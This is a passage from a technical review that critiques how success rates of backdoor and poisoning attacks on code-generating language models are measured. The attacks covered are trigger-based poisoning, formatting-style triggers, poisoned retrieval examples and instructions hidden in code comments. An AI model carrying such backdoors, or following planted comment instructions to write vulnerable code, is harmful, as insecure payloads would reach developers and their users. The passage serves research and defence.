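| G | 3 | 6 | Both | Clean only |
| H | 2 | 5 | Both | Clean only |
| I | 4 | 8 | Both | Both |
| J | 0 | 0 | Neither | Neither |

In the 1-and-1 version, six prompts change, all in the attacker's favor, so p = 2 / 2⁶ = 0.03. In the 2-and-7 version, three prompts change, two of them against the attacker. Rubel and colleagues print "n.c." ("not considered") instead of a p-value in such cases. Yet the trigger raised the share of completions with the payload from 9% to 43%. Prompt G counts against the attack even though the trigger doubled its number of payloads.

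A failure in the strict version therefore doesn't mean that the trigger had no effect. In the certificate test of the directional-map attack, for example, the trigger raised the small model's attack@10 from 21% to 43% and its per-completion rate from 5% to 17%. The trigger clearly works, but the attack is unreliable, so the result is significant in the 1-and-1 version (p < 0.01) and "n.c." in the 2-and-7 version.

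The test can detect less when few prompts change. When the mid-sized model had to copy the hashing payload from the copyright line, it did so at least once for 5% of the 91 triggered prompts and none of the clean ones. The published p-value is 0.06, which is the test's result when five prompts change, all in the same direction. It takes at least six such changes to get below 0.05.

Researchers can use the same test to compare a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one, which makes it suitable for contextual triggers. Aghakhani and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their path-traversal models. After ten further rounds of training on clean files, TrojanPuzzle still succeeded on ten of the 40 prompts (25%) within ten attempts. The unpoisoned model had written the payload for five. Even if those five were all among the ten, only five prompts would have changed, and p would be 0.06. With so few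 prompts, researchers can't be confident that the attack still had any effect.

### What an average over weaknesses hides

Pooling the results for several weaknesses gives more prompts, but the weaknesses often have little in common. On the small model, the directional-map attack had these per-completion rates:

| Weakness | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 7% | 64% |
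| Risky encryption | 5% | 57% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 5% | 41% |
| Certificate check | 5% | 17% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% | 1% |
| Password hashing | 1% | 1% |

The average rate on triggered prompts is 30%, but no single weakness has a rate within ten points of that. The attack works well on three weaknesses, poorly on one and not at all on two.

The six weaknesses provide only six observations for predicting the rate for a seventh, no matter how many prompts were used to test each one. If the six were a random sample of all weaknesses, a 95% interval for the average rate would run from about 1% to 59%. They are not a random sample, because researchers choose weaknesses for which they can find test files and a suitable payload.

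The averages for TrojanPuzzle have the same problem. After two rounds of fine-tuning, its attack@10 averaged 26% across four weaknesses. The rate for path traversal was about 55%, so the other three must have averaged about 17%. The base rates of the four weaknesses also differ, so their average, 3.75% at ten attempts, is too low for path traversal and too high for cross-site scripting.

Averages can also hide a change in the ranking of attacks. With comments as triggers, TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 35 of 40 files in Yan and colleagues' certificate test, slightly more than SIMPLE's 33. In the server test, it succeeded on four, compared with 29 for SIMPLE. Much of that gap comes from the missing quotation marks. If the invalid addresses counted, TrojanPuzzle would have 24. Across all three weaknesses, SIMPLE succeeded on 70% of the files and TrojanPuzzle on 39%. That difference is partly due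 to a formatting error in one test, but the averages make TrojanPuzzle look weaker in general.

### When the payload never appears

Unpoisoned models often produce zero hits, and a defender hopes for the same result after cleaning a poisoned model. But a test with 40 prompts also produces zero hits 13% of the time if the true attack@k is 5%, and 67% of the time if it is 1%.

Kaur describes how much finding no hits in 40 prompts should change someone's mind. If a defender wants to know whether a model's true rate is 10% or 5%, the result shifts the odds towards 5% by a factor of almost nine. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, it shifts them towards 0.5% by a factor of only 1.2, which is barely useful.

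A single hit can even favour the lower of two possible rates. One hit in 40 shifts the odds towards 5% over 10% by a factor of about four, because a rate of 10% would usually produce more hits. The same result shifts the odds towards 1% over 0.5% by a factor of 1.6. A clean result would be weaker evidence for choosing between those two rates.

The rarer the failure, the more prompts a test needs. According to Kaur, a tester needs 299 prompts to have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit when the true rate is 1%, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a defence has halved a 1% rate, the tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

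Real repositories often supply too few files to rule out a low rate. If Aghakhani and colleagues had tested on all 88 path-traversal files from their first search and found no payload, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence.

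## Do rates from cut files carry over to current coding assistants?

Even a precise success rate describes only the models and prompts tested. The main cut-file studies used small models that are now several years old and gave them only the code above the cursor. Tran and colleagues describe current tools, such as GitHub Copilot, Continue and Cursor, which can complete code, edit it, chat about it, or work as agents that build whole features. In these tools, unlike in the cut-file test, the model may see code after the cursor, other files in the project and written instructions. The test also leaves out later steps, in which an agent may run and revise its code and a developer may have to accept the result.

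### Old models and no clear trend with size

Schuster and colleagues attacked Pythia and a model based on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Aghakhani and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Rubel and colleagues attacked CodeGen models. The largest of these, with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.6% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt after fine-tuning on clean data. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the main model that Tran and colleagues attacked, solved 85.4% before poisoning, but it is no longer new either. The success rates for GPT-2 and CodeGen show what poisoning did to those models, but they are not sound estimates for today's assistants.

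Extrapolating from small models to large ones doesn't work either, because the rates follow no simple trend. With the directional-map attack, Rubel and colleagues found the payload in these shares of completions on triggered prompts:

| Weakness | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| Risky encryption | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 41% | 14% | 12% |
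| Certificate check | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Password hashing | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The average attack success rate falls from 30% on the smallest model to 20% on the largest, but the rate for path traversal rises, and the rate for encryption rises before dropping sharply. The rate for the certificate check also rises, but not because of the trigger. On clean prompts it rises from 5% to 11%, so the trigger adds 12 percentage points on the smallest model and 11 on the largest.

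Their version of TrojanPuzzle gave similarly uneven results. The path traversal attack was much weaker on the mid-sized model than on the other two. That model could copy a word from the trigger into its completion, but it tended not to write `send_file`. The researchers suggest that the models had learned different internal representations before the attack. They also built all the poisoned data with token embeddings from the smallest model, which may have suited some models better than others.

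Aghakhani and colleagues compared two model sizes. The SIMPLE attack did worse on the larger model, while TrojanPuzzle's result depended on the length of training.

Newer models show no trend with size either. Tran and colleagues poisoned four models, and attack success on triggered synthetic prompts averaged 86% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 65% for the 14-billion, 87% for the 32-billion and 88% for the 70-billion. The 14-billion model is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek retrained for step-by-step reasoning, so its low rate may have little to do with size. Limited hardware also forced the researchers to train the 70-billion model with a LoRA rank of 4 instead of 32. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on the rank. On the 7-billion model, increasing the rank from 4 to 32 raised the path-traversal rate on real scripts from 53.5% to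 64.3%.

### Code on both sides of the cursor

Programmers often work in the middle of a file, and the code below the cursor can help a model work out what is missing. *Fill-in-the-middle* prompting makes this possible for a model that still writes from left to right. The software puts the code before the cursor (the prefix) and the code after it (the suffix) into the prompt, with markers to tell them apart, and the model then writes the middle. To prepare a model for this, its developers take ordinary files, cut out a passage and move it to the end. The model learns

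P(middle | prefix, suffix)

whereas the cut-file test uses only

P(continuation | prefix)

The suffix, which is the code after the cursor, can lower an attack's success rate. Suppose the cursor is at the first call to `render_template` in `recipes.py`, inside `index()`. In a cut-file prompt, the only clue is the import. A fill-in-the-middle prompt also contains the whole `search()` function, which ends with the same safe call, so the model can imitate it.

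In other files, the suffix can raise the rate:

```python
def encrypt(data, key):
    # cursor here
    return cipher.encrypt(data)
```

The last line forces the model to create an object called `cipher`, so it will choose an encryption mode in more of its completions. Without that line, it could check the length of the key or use a different encryption library. The line may even favour ECB, because CBC needs a starting value that the recipient must also know, and this function returns only the encrypted data.

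The poisoned model in the earlier example made the security-relevant choice in 40% of its completions and took the insecure option in half of those, for a success rate of 20%. Suppose the suffix raises the share of completions that make the choice to 90%. If it also lowers the insecure share of those to 20%, the success rate falls slightly, to 18%. If the insecure share falls only to 40%, the success rate rises to 36%.

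The suffix can also supply the trigger or the word that TrojanPuzzle has to copy. But it takes up room in the context window, so the software may have to drop more of the code at the top of the file.

Tran and colleagues came closer to this situation than the cut-file studies did. They replaced one function in each script with the comment "Complete this function" and left the code below it in the prompt. But they did not test the same poisoned models without that code, so its effect on their rates is unknown. Shen and colleagues used SecRepoBench, which provides even more context, to test models in whole C and C++ projects, but those models were not poisoned.

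A direct test would run one model that supports fill-in-the-middle on the same files with and without the suffix, before and after poisoning. Researchers could also run the test with any safe calls in the suffix hidden, to find out how much of the difference comes from imitation.

### Coding style as a trigger

Tran and colleagues use the layout produced by Yapf, an automatic Python formatter, as their trigger. Unlike with earlier triggers, nobody has to add suspicious text to the victim's code, and researchers can test the same file with and without the trigger because reformatting doesn't change what a program does.

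The table gives the share of triggered prompts for which the 32-billion-parameter model wrote code with the targeted weakness. The same language model generated the synthetic scripts and the poison. The scripts in the other two columns come from the Stack, a large collection of public code.

| Weakness | Synthetic scripts | Real scripts with a relevant task | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
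| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

For input validation on relevant real scripts, the poisoned model wrote the weakness in 90.9% of cases when the scripts had Yapf's layout and 5.8% when they were unformatted. The original model did so in 3.4% of cases with either layout. Nearly all of the 90.9% therefore depends on both the poisoning and the layout.

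The rates fall from left to right in most rows, which shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The synthetic test scripts closely resemble the training scripts, though they were not used for training. A random script may have no place for the weakness, since a function that never uses a database can hardly contain an SQL injection.

The 83.2% for cross-site scripting is surprising for the same reason. Few randomly chosen functions need to put a visitor's input into a web page, and the original model never produced this weakness on these scripts, so the poisoned model probably often inserted web code where it didn't belong. CodeQL would count that code as a success, but a developer might well notice it.

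Because the scripts are real, the Qwen model may have seen the originals during pre-training. The only baseline is the model before fine-tuning, with no control model fine-tuned on clean scripts.

It is also unclear how specific the trigger is. The clean prompts are unformatted, so the model may have learned to react to tidy formatting in general. When the researchers changed some of Yapf's settings, the input-validation rate on the 7-billion model fell only from about 97% to about 91%. Many projects use a formatter. Tran and colleagues examined the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub and found that 68% of those they considered relevant require contributors to follow a coding style. If files formatted with Black, another popular tool, also trigger the attack, the attack would reach far more developers than the Yapf result suggests.

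The attacker is also more powerful here. In the cut-file studies, the attacker plants a few files in somebody else's training data, and poisoning 0.2% of that data can be enough. Here the attacker trains the whole model, with equal numbers of poisoned and harmless examples in the final stage, and then publishes it. The high rates therefore show what a malicious publisher can achieve, and they don't measure what a few files planted on GitHub would do to a model of this size.

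Asking a model for secure code may not protect the victim much. When the researchers added such a request to the synthetic prompts, the rates on triggered prompts changed by less than half a percentage point. But they used the same basic prompt template in training and testing, so a coding assistant with its own template could produce a different rate.

### When the poison is in the search results

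Gadey and colleagues left the model unchanged and poisoned the code examples that an assistant retrieves and adds to the prompt. They added 85 poisoned examples to a collection of 12,053 harmless ones. Each prompt combined a written request for Java or C code with three examples from the collection.

Because an attack has to get past both the search and the model, its success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(weakness | retrieved)

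In the main test, the search returned the poisoned example for all 85 requests. The 13-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote code with the weakness for 79 of them (93%). The other two models did so for 68 (80%).

When the researchers gave Code Llama harmless versions of the same examples, it still wrote the targeted weakness for 25 requests (29%), so the poison added about 64 percentage points. The increase varied greatly by type of weakness. The count rose from zero to all ten requests for input validation, but only from three to five for unsafe deserialization.

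Each request describes the task for which the researchers had built a poisoned example, so the requests are not held out in any useful sense. The test therefore measures success only when the attacker has correctly guessed what the victim will ask for. Rewording the requests hardly changed the result (78 successes instead of 79), but the tasks stayed the same.

A smaller test with 50 unrelated tasks from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark, is more informative about requests that the attacker did not foresee. The search returned a poisoned example for eight of them, and the model wrote the weakness for six of those eight. The success rate is

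8/50 × 6/8 = 12%

with a 95% interval from 6% to 24%. Some of these six might have occurred without the poison, which only a run of the same 50 tasks on the clean collection could show. Even at face value, 12% is far below the 80% to 93% in the main test. The poisoned examples remained influential once the model saw them, but it rarely saw them.

Security advice in the prompt helped here, though it did not help against the coding-style attack. CodeGuarder, a defence that adds such advice, reduced the success rate from 93% to 71% on Code Llama and from 80% to 40% on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The two attacks differ in many ways, but a model that has not been trained to write the weakness may be easier to steer away from it.

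The scoring rule also affected these results. With a different language model as the judge, Qwen's success rate without the defence rose from 80% to 100% on the same code.

Unlike the cut-file test, this design includes written requests and code from outside the current file. It still covers only a single response from a fairly small model, which never runs its code or receives the rest of the victim's project.

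### Instructions hidden in comments

An attacker may not need to poison anything if the model follows instructions in the code. *Hidden in the Comments* tests this with 700 small, unfinished Flask programs. In one, a visitor supplies the name of a program, and a comment contains an instruction to run it as an operating-system command. The model receives the code before and after the comment and returns the completed file.

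The researchers tested ten open models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completed programs contained a weakness of at least medium severity. Size again made no clear difference. A model with 3 billion parameters had the highest rate, and the model with 13 billion had one of the lowest, at 77.6%. On 700 ordinary Python tasks, the rates were between 1.7% and 5.1%.

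The ordinary tasks are a poor control for the effect of the comment. Every attack program passes a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, whereas most of the ordinary tasks give little opportunity to introduce a vulnerability. The gap between the two rates therefore reflects both the comment and the task, as the paper acknowledges. A better control would keep each program and replace only the comment, for example with a request to run the command only if its name is on an approved list. Researchers would then have to check for the specific weakness, because a scanner might flag some of the surrounding code in both versions.

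The prompt also tells the model to complete every part marked as a to-do, so the insecure code appears to be something the developer asked for. The test therefore shows that these models carry out plainly insecure requests, but it doesn't measure how often they would follow a comment that the developer never meant as an instruction.

This experiment involves no training, so there is no poisoned data to hold the prompts out from. It uses 700 different programs with one completion each, which avoids the small samples and repeated completions of the cut-file studies. But the researchers wrote the programs for the test, so the prompts are less realistic than files from repositories.

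The models are also much smaller than the strongest ones available. The only evidence on a stronger model is one example from July 2026, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to let users change administrative settings but wrote the code when the same request appeared as a to-do comment.

### Agents that check their own work

An agent can write a payload, run a scanner, notice the problem and try again. Suppose it writes the payload with probability p on each attempt, and its checks detect a payload with probability d. If it starts again after each detection and the attempts are independent, the probability that the payload remains in the final code is

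p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 30% and d = 80%, this probability is 8%. If the payload is disguised well enough that the checks never detect it, it stays at 30%. Two attacks with the same rate in a cut-file test could therefore pose very different risks in an agent. The 8% is probably too low for a real agent, because a model that has written the payload once is likely to write it again in the same place.

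Agents also write far more code than autocomplete tools. If an agent faces ten independent situations of this kind in one project, each with an 8% risk, the chance that at least one payload remains is about 57%.

Neither Syros and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured how often a poisoned agent writes a chosen payload and then removes it after a test or scan, so their agent experiments don't establish how large the real risk is.

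### Would a developer accept the payload?

A vulnerable suggestion does harm only if it ends up in a program. Yan and colleagues had ten people complete two programming tasks in their laboratory with an assistant built into a code editor. The participants had 5.7 years of programming experience on average, and six had a background in security. None of the ten knew that the study was about insecure suggestions.

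For the first task, a small web application, the assistant used a model poisoned with CodeBreaker and suggested code with two payloads. Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one payload, mostly by copying the code without examining it closely. The tenth, who had security experience, made small changes but left the vulnerabilities in place.

The result makes it plausible that many developers would accept such code, but ten people are too few to estimate the acceptance rate reliably. The 95% interval for nine out of ten runs from 60% to 98%. If 30% of suggestions contained the payload, and developers were equally likely to accept it wherever it appeared, it would enter the program in 18% to 29% of cases.

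The comparison with an unpoisoned model is weaker still. Every participant used the poisoned model first, for the web application, and the clean model second, for a chat server. The model, task and order changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. By the researchers' count, eight participants accepted the poisoned model's code and seven accepted the clean model's, and a statistical test found no significant difference. With so few people, the test would have missed even a large difference. If all ten had accepted the clean code and only six the poisoned code, the result would still have fallen just short of significance.

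Conditions in the laboratory also differed from those of ordinary work. The participants wrote small programs for a study, with no colleagues to review the code. They could search the internet but not use other language models, so they couldn't ask one whether the suggested code was safe.
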